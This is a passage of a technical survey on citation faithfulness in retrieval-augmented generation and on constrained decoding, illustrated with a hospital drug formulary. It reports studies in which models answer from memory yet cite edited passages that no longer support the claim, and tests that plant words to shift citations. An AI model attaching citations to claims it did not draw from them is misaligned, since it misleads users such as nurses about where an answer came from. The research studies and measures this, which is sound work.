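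Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

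When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited that passage somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases. It did so in 100% of cases in the control, which left out the planted words, so the high rates came from how the researchers had chosen the passages, not from the planted words. The main comparison used retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim. In that comparison, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

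The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies. It fits the Joker case poorly because the planted fragment stops before naming the role. Even so, the test only shows that citations can follow matching words, not whether the answer itself came from memory.

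### Changing a fact to see which value returns

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the origin of the answer more directly. Applied to the formulary, their method would work like this:

1. Ask for the renal dose and find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question. Here it is 5 mg.
2. Replace that value with a false one, such as 7 mg, everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
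3. Ask the same question again. If the model answers 7 mg, it used the passages. If it answers 5 mg, it relied on parametric memory. If it gives neither value, discard the case.

A model can read the original value from a passage's title. An early version of the test changed the text but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. Correcting this lowered the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

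Most of the edited values were years. In one case, the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model gave the true date, 1037, and cited two of those passages. In another, the model followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was false.

The main experiment used 800 factual questions per model. The table shows the share of claims that came from memory, grouped by how far the researchers moved the year.

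| Model | Parameters | Moved 2–5 years | Moved 18–40 years (default) | Moved 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | not tested | 1.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | not tested | 8.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | not tested | 15.7% | not tested |

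Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the smallest and largest models, since the confidence intervals of the three largest overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size, because Llama relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

Larger models may rely on memory more because they have memorized more. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. In a hospital, claims about well-known doses of common drugs would therefore be the most likely to come from memory, and claims about the hospital's own rules the least likely.

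The rates also rise with the size of the change, because models are more likely to reject an implausible value. Abbas and colleagues point out that rejecting an impossible date can be good judgment, so they treat the smallest change as the fairest test of provenance. In a confined system, though, when an approved dose looks wrong, the model should flag it or abstain rather than substitute its own figure and cite the entry.

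In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the edited value but also gave the value it remembered and said the source looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the largest model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to other claims. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had citations, even though every passage that had contained the remembered value had been changed to give a different one. So a citation is not evidence that the model used the passages.

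These results cover only small open models, and nobody knows whether the rise with model size continues in the far larger commercial ones. The method also needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, so it can't determine where a statement such as "Do not combine with alcohol" came from. On two other sets of questions, only about a fifth of the answers had such a number, and the rates were based on just three claims from memory in one set and four in the other. Three annotators who did not see the automatic labels judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority view matched the labels in 82.8% of cases.

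### How a model comes to attach a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the computation that produces citations in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how much more likely the model was to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

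The decision to cite depended on many components throughout the model. Early layers detected when the same name appeared in both the document and the question, as "Uganda" does in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" Swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Middle layers combined this signal with others, and late layers raised the probability of a bracket.

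The activation at the answer word was not among the most decisive for the citation. One would expect it to matter a great deal if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can be a separate process that runs alongside answering. In the formulary, a citation might then be triggered just because the drug's name appears in both the question and the entry, whatever dose the model gives.

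Their attempts to steer the model also suggest that citing sources and producing answers are separate processes. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed whether the answers were correct. A developer could thus make a model cite more often without making it use its sources more. However, van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produces its answers, so the separation is an inference.

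### Distorted and unsuitable sources on the open web

The largest count of citation failures comes from systems that search the open web. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five providers 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where users answer each other's questions, and downloaded the pages the models cited. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 citations that they could evaluate.

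The language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether each sentence reflected its cited source, and 30.6% of citations failed. In most of these failures, the page did not contain the claim at all. The model also classified each question's subject and each source's type, and an expert-validated table gave a suitability rating for each combination. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources.

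The judge agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 items. However, it read pages downloaded separately, which may differ from what the model saw, and the researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses.

Models that distorted their sources less tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 took only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but distorted 42.3%. Claude Haiku took 30.1% from unsuitable sources but distorted only 12.3%. No model did well on both measures. Models from the same provider had similar results, which suggests that the choice of sources depends more on the provider's search system than on the model. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from few independent cases.

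A curated corpus would remove most of the unsuitable sources, since a hospital would not approve a wellness blog. If the corpus stores its own copies, it would also remove dead links, which made up 2.1% to 15.5% of citations depending on the model. With the sources fixed, a developer could choose a model mainly for how accurately it represents them. But the models' accuracy ranking might change on a formulary, because some may have scored well partly by citing pages that are easy to summarize.

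Better sources would probably not reduce distortion. Of all citations in CiteTrace, 22.2% distorted a source that was suitable and whose purpose also fitted the question. Suitable sources accounted for 72.9% of citations, so the rate of distortion among them was at least

22.2 / 72.9 ≈ 30%

This is about the same as the overall rate. The legal systems in the previous section also made unsupported claims, even though they searched only official texts.

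Curation also leaves unsuitable passages within suitable documents. Seo and colleagues rate sources by type, so they would presumably accept a formulary for any question about doses. A sentence in it giving a 10 mg dose would then pass, even for a patient who needs 5 mg.

### Which remedies reach which failures

Pointers generated by software, such as those in Anthropic's citation feature, prevent citations to sources that do not exist, but they do not prevent the other three failures. Some claims may also have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who extract data to check that each field has a citation, because the system does not guarantee one.

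Developers can also decide how much text each citation covers. The default is to split the text into sentences, so a citation can show the 10 mg sentence without the exception for renal impairment. If the hospital instead supplies each drug's entry as a single block, every citation to the entry will include the exception, though the nurse still has to read it.

The simplest automatic checks test only whether a source exists. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, broken links fell below 1% of citations. Such a tool does not check whether the page supports the claim, and a page that loads can still contradict it.

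Entailment checkers are classifiers that estimate whether a passage entails a claim, but their accuracy varies with the kind of text. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. On short claims, one entailment model scored the supported claim above the unsupported one in 90% of pairs. On one set of long answers, it did so in only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. MiniCheck, a model built for this task, was steadier at 88% and 85%. A language model used as a judge had no such large drops, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best scorer. A hospital should therefore test a checker on its own labeled answers before relying on it.

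Entailment checkers can't detect which claims a model made from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried four of them on the answers from their substitution test. A useful checker would score claims from memory lower than claims from the passages, but on average the four did so in only 53% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it remembers. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would find support and pass the citation, but it does not explain this result, because the edits had removed the remembered value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the stated value, compared with 96.5% for the other cited claims. Searching the passages for the stated value would have separated the two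 groups almost perfectly. The checkers probably missed the contradiction because the claim and the passage were otherwise so similar.

Software can therefore catch a wrong dose by comparing numbers and units exactly, but no comparison of texts can reveal provenance when the passage agrees. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory by comparing the model's probabilities for the value with and without the passages. This ranked 79% of pairs correctly on average. To decide whether such a detector is worth using, they compare the two kinds of error. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only when

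share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a wrong flag and a missed error are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are right, and the best result was 45%. If a missed error is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17%. Flagging then reduced the weighted total of errors by up to 46%, but only for the largest Qwen model and only by flagging 35% of its claims.

The substitution test is more useful as an audit. It requires only editing passages and asking again, so a hospital could change doses in a test copy of its formulary and count how often the system still gives the old ones. This gives an error rate for the whole system but does not identify which live answers came from memory.

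Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B in this way. None followed planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on web text. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. It supplied fixed passages, so it does not show how the agents cite when they search for themselves. Training probably did not improve the citations because the reward depends only on the answer, not on which passage the model cites.

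Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever its citation moves to a passage with planted words. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The penalty might teach a model to ignore planted words without making it rely more on the passages it cites.

None of these remedies would stop the system from giving the nurse the 10 mg sentence. The system would pass even the substitution test, because if an auditor changed 10 mg to 12 mg in the formulary, a faithful model would answer 12 mg.

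## Constraining decoding to the text of the corpus

A system cannot misstate a passage if it quotes it correctly instead of paraphrasing it, but language models often make copying errors. A model generates a quotation one token at a time, like any other text, so one wrong token can make the quotation inaccurate even when the source is in the prompt. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would depart from the corpus.

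### Errors in copying

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models copy a requested passage exactly. Their 765 test cases covered contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, Python code and random strings that resemble security keys. They counted a copy as a failure if it had a single wrong character, but ignored harmless differences in spacing.

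Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters succeeded in 51.9% of cases on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate of the larger models in the comparison, reached 82.5% overall but only 56.0% on contracts. The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

Some models departed from the source in the middle of a passage. One, copying a random key, wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". Others overran the end of the passage or stopped too early. One model, asked for a full laboratory procedure, stopped at the period after the first sentence. In a formulary, the same mistake could cut off the exception for renal impairment.

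A model may fail the task even though it can copy text. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the three small models on examples of the task, the models' contract scores rose from below 20% to at least 90%. Before fine-tuning, the models had probably misjudged which text to return or how to format it.

Zhang and colleagues also built CopyGen, an add-on that leaves the language model unchanged. It can start copying once the last five tokens of the output match a stretch of the source. It proposes further tokens to copy, then checks them one by one, comparing the model's score for the next source token with its score for the highest-scoring alternative. Copying errors cluster where the two scores are close, so a small trained component adjusts the difference between them. CopyGen keeps copying until the adjusted difference favors the alternative.

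CopyGen raised the small models' average from 51.9% to 70.3%, though the average on contracts was still only 23.6%. It improves copying but does not guarantee it, because its adjustments are learned estimates and the model generates freely whenever CopyGen is not copying.

### Blocking forbidden tokens

A guarantee requires a rule that the model cannot outvote. At each step t, a program works out which tokens would keep the answer within the corpus and blocks the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probabilities as

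P_masked(token) = P(token) / Z_t if the rule allows the token, and 0 otherwise

Z_t = sum of P(token) over all allowed tokens

Z_t is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens before the program intervened. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose the formulary gives a renal dose of 5 mg for one drug and 2.5 mg for another, in otherwise identical sentences. After "Reduce the dose to", the model gives "5" a probability of 0.5, "2.5" a probability of 0.3 and "half" a probability of 0.2. No sentence in the formulary continues this phrase with "half", so the program sets that probability to zero. The remaining probabilities sum to Z_t = 0.8, and dividing by Z_t gives 0.625 for "5" and 0.375 for "2.5".

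The program sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity. The softmax function then gives that token a probability of exactly zero, which an instruction in the prompt cannot achieve.

The rule must allow at least one token at every step, because otherwise Z_t is zero and the division fails. The developer also needs access to the model's scores at every step, so masking doesn't work through a commercial interface that returns only finished text.

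### Prefix trees, indexes and grammars

The program has to find the allowed tokens quickly, since it does so at every step. For a list of whole sentences, it can use a prefix tree, also called a trie. Sentences that begin alike share a path from the root and branch where they first differ. The tree for the two sentences in the drug's entry branches at the root into "The" and "Reduce". The program follows the path that matches the answer so far, and the branches at that point are the allowed tokens. It allows the token that ends the answer only where a sentence ends. Every path leads to a complete sentence, so the program never runs out of allowed tokens partway through.

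*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, an early system of this kind that finds Wikipedia articles by generating their titles. GENRE could generate only titles stored in a prefix tree, which held about 6 million of them and took up some 600 MB. The number of titles did not affect the time per search, because the program looked only at the branches below its current point in the tree.

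If a quotation may start and stop anywhere, a prefix tree of sentences is too restrictive, and the program needs a full-text index. One way to build one is to sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This groups all the occurrences of "dose is" together, so the program can find what comes next in each. SEAL, a search system from 2022, used a compressed index of this type to let a model generate any stretch of text in its corpus, and then looked up which documents contained it.

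A full-text index lets the model stop anywhere, so it may answer just "10 mg" and leave out the words "usual adult". A hospital that wants its pharmacist to have approved every possible answer as a unit should build its tree from whole sentences or whole entries.

Many tools for constrained decoding start instead from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building up text from parts. Such a grammar can require every opening bracket to have a closing one, and it can describe a fixed formulary by listing its sentences. But it can't express the rule "repeat the input" for inputs that change with every question. A program that checks text against a context-free grammar uses a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, so it can check whether the second half of a text reverses the first, but not whether it repeats the first in the same order. To make a model copy from newly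 retrieved passages, developers have to build a new rule for each question or track the model's position in the passage directly.

### Constrained tagging

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, track the position. Their method asks the model to repeat an entire input text and to put tags around the spans that matter, such as the part of a legal passage that answers a question. Applied to the formulary, it would work like this:

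1. The program gives the model the drug's entry and the nurse's question, and places a cursor at the start of the entry.
2. At each step, it allows only tokens that continue the entry from the cursor or that form part of a valid tag.
3. When the model copies a token, the cursor moves forward by the same amount. When the model opens or closes a tag, the program notes where the cursor stands.
4. The model can end its answer only when the cursor has reached the end of the entry.
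5. Software cuts out the tagged span and shows it to the nurse with its exact position.

A program called a finite-state machine switches between these rules. It is always in one of a few states, such as copying outside a span, writing a tag or copying inside a span, and the state determines which kinds of token it allows.

The method also has to handle spans that begin in the middle of a token, and tokens that can contain only some of a character's bytes. Štulc and Drchal therefore store the model's vocabulary in a prefix tree of bytes. The program searches this tree for every token that matches the start of the text after the cursor. This lets a span start or end between any two characters.

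Because the cursor records where each tag opens, the method also guarantees correct attribution, even if the same sentence appears in several entries.

The constraint guarantees that the output repeats the input exactly, with only valid tags added, if the model finishes its answer. Štulc and Drchal tested this with six open models on six datasets. Of 255,312 constrained generations, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input in full, and none contained a copying error. In some, a model with a reasoning phase, which the constraint leaves free, never reached an answer. In others, the model ran out of its 18,000-token allowance while still copying, so the copy was correct but incomplete.

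The failure rate was much higher for long inputs than for ordinary ones. Ten of the failures came from the 252,930 generations with ordinary inputs, a rate of 0.004%. The other 46 came from about 2,400 generations whose inputs each joined 64 sentences, a rate of about 1.9%. In the worst case, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning enabled, on one dataset, 13.7% of the generations with long inputs did not finish. A hospital that supplies long entries would have to set a generous limit and treat every unfinished answer as an abstention.

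Without the constraint, models given the same prompts failed to reproduce the input in 34.6% of cases, in the model settings where Štulc and Drchal compared all their methods. The constraint did not measurably slow the generation of each token, but copying the whole input takes time. On legal passages, models without reasoning generated 3.6 times as many tokens when copying the input as when returning a list of short quotations.

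### Returning passage numbers instead of text

Software can give the same guarantee without making the model copy anything. The sentences of the formulary are numbered in advance, the model returns a number, and ordinary code looks up the sentence and displays it. If no sentence has that number, the code shows a notice that the system has no answer.

Štulc and Drchal mention a related approach in which the model returns numeric positions in the text, which they note requires accurate counting. Printing a number next to each sentence removes most of that difficulty, because the model only has to copy the number. This design works with any model, including those behind commercial interfaces, and its guarantee depends on a few lines of code that a hospital can inspect.

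The drawback of selecting whole units is that someone must define them beforehand. The model cannot select half a sentence or a span that crosses two units, although for a formulary this may well be an advantage. The remaining case for constrained decoding is strongest where nobody can foresee which spans users will need, as with contract clauses of varying length.

### How masking can favor the wrong sentence

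Masking guarantees that the model stays within the corpus, but it can change which sentence the model is most likely to produce. Suppose the nurse asks about a patient with renal impairment, and the prefix tree holds the two sentences of the drug's entry. The model starts with "The" with probability 0.6 and with "Reduce" with probability 0.4. The probability that it then continues exactly as the formulary does is 0.1 after "The" and 0.9 after "Reduce".

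One possible explanation for these figures is that, without the constraint, the model would write "The dose should be reduced to 5 mg in renal impairment." That answer is correct, but its wording is not in the formulary.

Ideally, the restriction would preserve the relative probabilities that the unrestricted model assigns to the permitted sentences. The unrestricted model produces the 10 mg sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the 5 mg sentence with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These sum to 0.42, so conditioning on the whole sentence being permitted gives probabilities of 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 for the 10 mg sentence and 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86 for the 5 mg sentence.

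Step-by-step masking gives a different result. Both first words are allowed, so the program changes nothing at the first step. After "The", it blocks every continuation except the one in the formulary, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The 10 mg sentence therefore has a probability of 0.6, the same as its first word.

| Sentence | First word | Stays in the corpus | Both | Conditioning on whole sentences | Step-by-step masking |
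|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment." | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.4 |

A model gives the wrong sentence 60% of the time when it samples its tokens, and every time when it always picks the most probable one. The model had the right answer but gave the wrong sentence because its first word led to a different sentence in the corpus.

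The general formula shows where the distortion comes from. Nguyen and colleagues derive the probability of a complete permitted answer under masking as

P_masked(answer) = P(answer) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens. The product in the denominator differs from answer to answer. It is 0.1 for the 10 mg sentence and 0.9 for the 5 mg sentence, which gives 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. Conditioning on whole sentences divides both by the same number, 0.42, and so preserves their ratio. Masking gives the largest boost to the sentences that the model was least inclined to finish.

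Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the effect in Mixtral. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a rule that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. Under masking, only about 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model's first digit was 0 about half the time, and the only string the rule allowed after that was 00000.

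*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a model check tokens that a faster process has proposed. The usual constrained versions also target the step-by-step distribution, so they have the same distortion.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless argue that masking does not harm accuracy. Masking divides the probability of a permitted answer by the product of the Z_t, each of which is at most 1, so it never lowers the probability of the correct answer if that answer is permitted. In the example, the probability of the 5 mg sentence rises from 0.36 to 0.4.

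Their proof, however, treats one exact string as the only correct answer. If the model's other continuations after "The" all state the right dose in different words, its unrestricted chance of telling the nurse the right dose is 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90. Masking reduces this to 0.40, while conditioning on whole sentences would give 0.86. The hospital has good reasons to forbid the paraphrases, but it would want their probability to go to the permitted sentence with the same meaning. Masking moves it to whichever permitted sentence starts with the same word.

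*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the accuracy that open models lose when they answer in formats such as JSON, a standard layout for data, to the instructions in the prompt, and only a small part to masking. This is only partly reassuring, because masking can distort the output much more when the constraint is a corpus. A format leaves the wording of the answer largely free, so Z_t can stay close to 1 at most steps, but a corpus forbids almost every wording.

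The proof also assumes that the correct answer is permitted. If the formulary does not contain one, a masked model must still produce a formulary sentence, unless the tree includes a fixed notice of abstention. The prompt should give the exact wording of that notice. Otherwise the model may start to decline in other words, and the mask will force it to output a formulary sentence instead, such as one that gives a dose.

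### Corrections and their price

An exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a permitted text. Park and colleagues call this second factor expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.1 after "The" and 0.9 after "Reduce", so the two words would have weights of 0.06 and 0.36.

This factor is hard to compute because it is a sum over every permitted continuation, and for most grammars the number of continuations is huge or infinite. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by letting the model write freely and discarding answers until one is in the corpus. In the example, this takes 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4 attempts on average. With realistic sentences, a model might need thousands of attempts to produce the exact wording by chance.

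Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, uses earlier attempts to correct the probabilities in later ones. Suppose the first attempt, which uses ordinary masking, produces the 10 mg sentence. The program records how much probability it blocked, and this record shows that only 0.1 of the probability after "The" can lead to a sentence in the corpus. It therefore lowers the weight of "The" from 0.6 to 0.06 and leaves "Reduce" at 0.4 for now. On the next attempt, the model starts with "The" with probability 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13. With more attempts, the probabilities approach the correct ones.

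That approach can be slow. Park and colleagues ran 2,000 attempts on each test problem, and on some the distribution had barely improved by the end. The effect on correct answers was also mixed. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct solutions and masking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that when most outputs are forbidden, ASAp can require nearly as much computation as rejection sampling, because the number of errors to discover grows exponentially with the length of the text.

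Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, move the computation to a preparation phase. Their method, SHIM, uses 1,000 unrestricted outputs to train a small model to predict whether the finished text will be valid, given the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. This prediction serves as the correction factor during generation. SHIM keeps the mask in place, which preserves its guarantee.

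They compared the methods on 14 grammars for short logical formulas and on four database queries.

| Method | Average time per formula | Average time per database query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 2.97 s | 3.86 s |
| SHIM, simpler version | 2.52 s | 4.78 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 3.64 s | 4.54 s |
| ASAp | 16.62 s | 80.44 s |

On the formulas, SHIM came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did. ASAp, which Özgü and colleagues stopped after 100 samples, was on average farther from it than masking was. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample. On one of the four queries, however, both versions of SHIM in the table did worse than masking.

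SHIM may not suit a verified corpus. Its training requires some valid outputs, and a model that writes freely will rarely reproduce a formulary sentence word for word. The right correction also depends on the question. Starting with "The" is harmless if the patient's kidneys work normally, but a correction based only on the position in the text would be the same whether or not they do.

A remedy that takes less computation is to have the model write an unrestricted draft, which the program adds to the context before it turns on the mask. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to reduce the distortion that masking causes at each step. It measures the distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under masking, the divergence equals log(1 / Z_t), where Z_t is the total probability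 the model gives to the permitted tokens, so a larger Z_t means less distortion. If the draft reads "This patient has renal impairment, so the reduced dose applies", the model becomes more likely to start with "Reduce" and to continue in the words of the formulary. The draft is not restricted to the corpus, so the nurse must not see it.

*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask applied. The model generates constrained answers, receives a reward for each complete answer, and adjusts its choices accordingly. It could learn this way that "The" is a bad first word for answers to questions about renal impairment. Training changes the model's preferences without computing the exact correction, and it requires a reward function that can identify the right passage.

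Most of this research concerns grammars with too many valid outputs to list. A verified corpus is finite, so the program can calculate the model's unrestricted probability for every permitted sentence and pick the most probable one. De Cao and colleagues considered this for their 6 million titles and judged that it would take too much computation. But if a search has already narrowed the choice to ten passages with 20 sentences each, the program only has to score 200 sentences. In the example, it would compare 0.06 with 0.36 and return the 5 mg sentence.

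GENRE uses a compromise called beam search, which keeps the best few partial answers at each step, typically ten, and compares them when they are complete. It blocks forbidden tokens but does not divide by Z_t, so its final scores are the model's original probabilities. De Cao and colleagues tried scoring with and without the division and found it more effective without. If the search kept two partial answers, it would retain both "The" and "Reduce" and find the right sentence, but if it kept only one, it would discard "Reduce" at the first step.

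Having the model output passage numbers avoids almost all of the distortion. If each number is a single token, the model makes only one choice, so step-by-step masking gives the same result as conditioning on the whole answer. The model can still choose the wrong number, but not because of the masking.

### What the mask guarantees

Masking guarantees that every finished answer is either a string that occurs exactly in the corpus or the fixed notice of abstention. This assumes that the program built its tree or index from the approved file, that the mask covers every token the user sees, and that no later software alters the text. In constrained tagging, the program first converts letters that computers can store in several ways to a standard encoding, so the copy is exact only relative to that encoding.

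The guarantee also helps when the hospital lowers a renal dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. Once the program has rebuilt the tree for that drug's entry, a model trained on the old dose can no longer output it. A tree for the whole formulary offers less protection, because another drug's entry may still contain the sentence "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment." and the model could output that sentence for the wrong drug. The hospital should therefore restrict the tree to the entry in question or put the drug's name at the start of every sentence.

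A prefix tree alone does not guarantee correct attribution, because it merges identical sentences into one path, which doesn't identify the copy the model is quoting. A cursor or a passage number avoids this.

A mask cannot guarantee that the model chooses the right passage, and an exact quotation from the wrong one can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested a decoder that allowed only continuations consistent with the source. It copied the requested passage exactly in 51.6% of cases, about as often as the models without any constraint. They explain that such rules cannot reliably determine where the requested span starts and stops. The decoder failed every time on contracts because the task required the clauses to appear inside JSON, which the rule did not allow for.

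Štulc and Drchal's results on legal questions show the gap most clearly. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage, and for these the model was supposed to return the passage without tags. Every span the models tagged was an exact part of the passage, at a known position, but only 7.2% of the spans matched the reference answer exactly, and 66.9% did not overlap with any reference answer. The smallest model did much worse than the others, which lowered the average. Without the constraint, the share of spans with no overlap was lower, at 41.6%, but the models also missed more of the true answers. Štulc and Drchal suggest that copying the whole passage makes the model choose at every candidate whether to open a tag, and that it tends to open one too often.

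## Exact quotations that mislead the reader

Some systems show the user only quotations, so the model cannot add words of its own. Developers sometimes describe these systems as free of hallucinations, but a user such as a nurse still has to work out what a quoted sentence means, usually without the text around it.

### A system that answers only in quotations

VerbatimRAG, an open-source program, works this way. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, used it to answer questions from the ACL Anthology, a public library of about 120,000 research papers on language technology. The program takes four steps:

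1. Software converts each paper to plain text and cuts it at section boundaries into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters, each labeled with its section titles.
2. A search program fetches the chunks that best match the user's query.
3. An extractor picks out the spans in each chunk that help to answer the query, or none if the chunk is irrelevant.
4. The user sees these spans word for word.

A language model can serve as the extractor, but Recski and colleagues also trained a much smaller classifier to do this. The classifier labels each token in a chunk as evidence or not, and software cuts out the passages labeled as evidence, so the classifier cannot make a copying error. The quotation exactly matches the converted text, in which placeholders replace figures and some formulas.

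To test the extractors, the researchers paired each of 20 queries generated by a language model with its top five chunks and marked the most relevant spans by hand. They found 78 such spans in 47 of the 100 pairs and nothing relevant in the other 53.

They scored each extractor by comparing its words with the words they had marked. Precision is the share of the extractor's words that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that the extractor found. F1 combines the two:

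F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks the nine words "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment", and an extractor returns "The usual adult dose is 10 mg. Reduce the dose to 5 mg". Six of its 13 words match, so precision is 46%, recall is 67% and F1 is 55%. The best extractor in the test scored slightly lower.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
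| Trained classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the best language model tested | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more broadly | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

About a third of the words the classifier quoted were ones the annotators had not marked, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked. "Hallucination-free" in the paper's title therefore means only that the quotations are verbatim, not that they are relevant or complete.

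One query was for the number of training examples left after downsampling, which means discarding part of a dataset. A retrieved chunk contained many statistics about a dataset but no mention of downsampling. The classifier correctly returned nothing, but four other extractors returned quotations from the chunk, including tables of dataset sizes. A user could easily mistake one of those genuine numbers for the answer.

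F1 is also a poor measure of harm, because it counts all words equally. If an extractor drops the first two words of "Do not exceed 5 mg a day in patients with renal impairment", it scores 91% on that sentence.

The scores also depend on the annotators' judgment, and Recski and colleagues call the choice of spans difficult and subjective. For one query about algorithms that analyze sentence structure, they reduced a passage of 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92, but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another. They concede that perhaps only a specialist in such algorithms could judge these passages reliably, and they could not properly measure agreement between annotators. With only 20 queries, the classifier's five-point lead over GLM-5 is weak evidence that it is better. Annotators would probably agree more about a formulary, where questions are narrower.

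A system that puts its own answer next to a quotation can also quote exactly and still give a wrong answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested four language models that had to infer facts from public records and cite the evidence. Even when every quotation was verbatim, only 49% to 73% of the answers were correct, depending on the model. The paper explains that the model produces the answer and the quotation together, and nothing ensures that the answer follows from the quotation.

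### Five ways an excerpt can mislead

An excerpt can mislead even if every sentence in it is relevant. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied programs that summarize an article by copying parts of it, and sorted the programs' failures into five types. Two involve coreference, the link between a word such as "it" and what it refers to. Another two involve discourse, the links between statements that words such as "but" and "therefore" express. The fifth covers anything else that misleads.

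The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Full text in the formulary | Quoted excerpt | What the nurse may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
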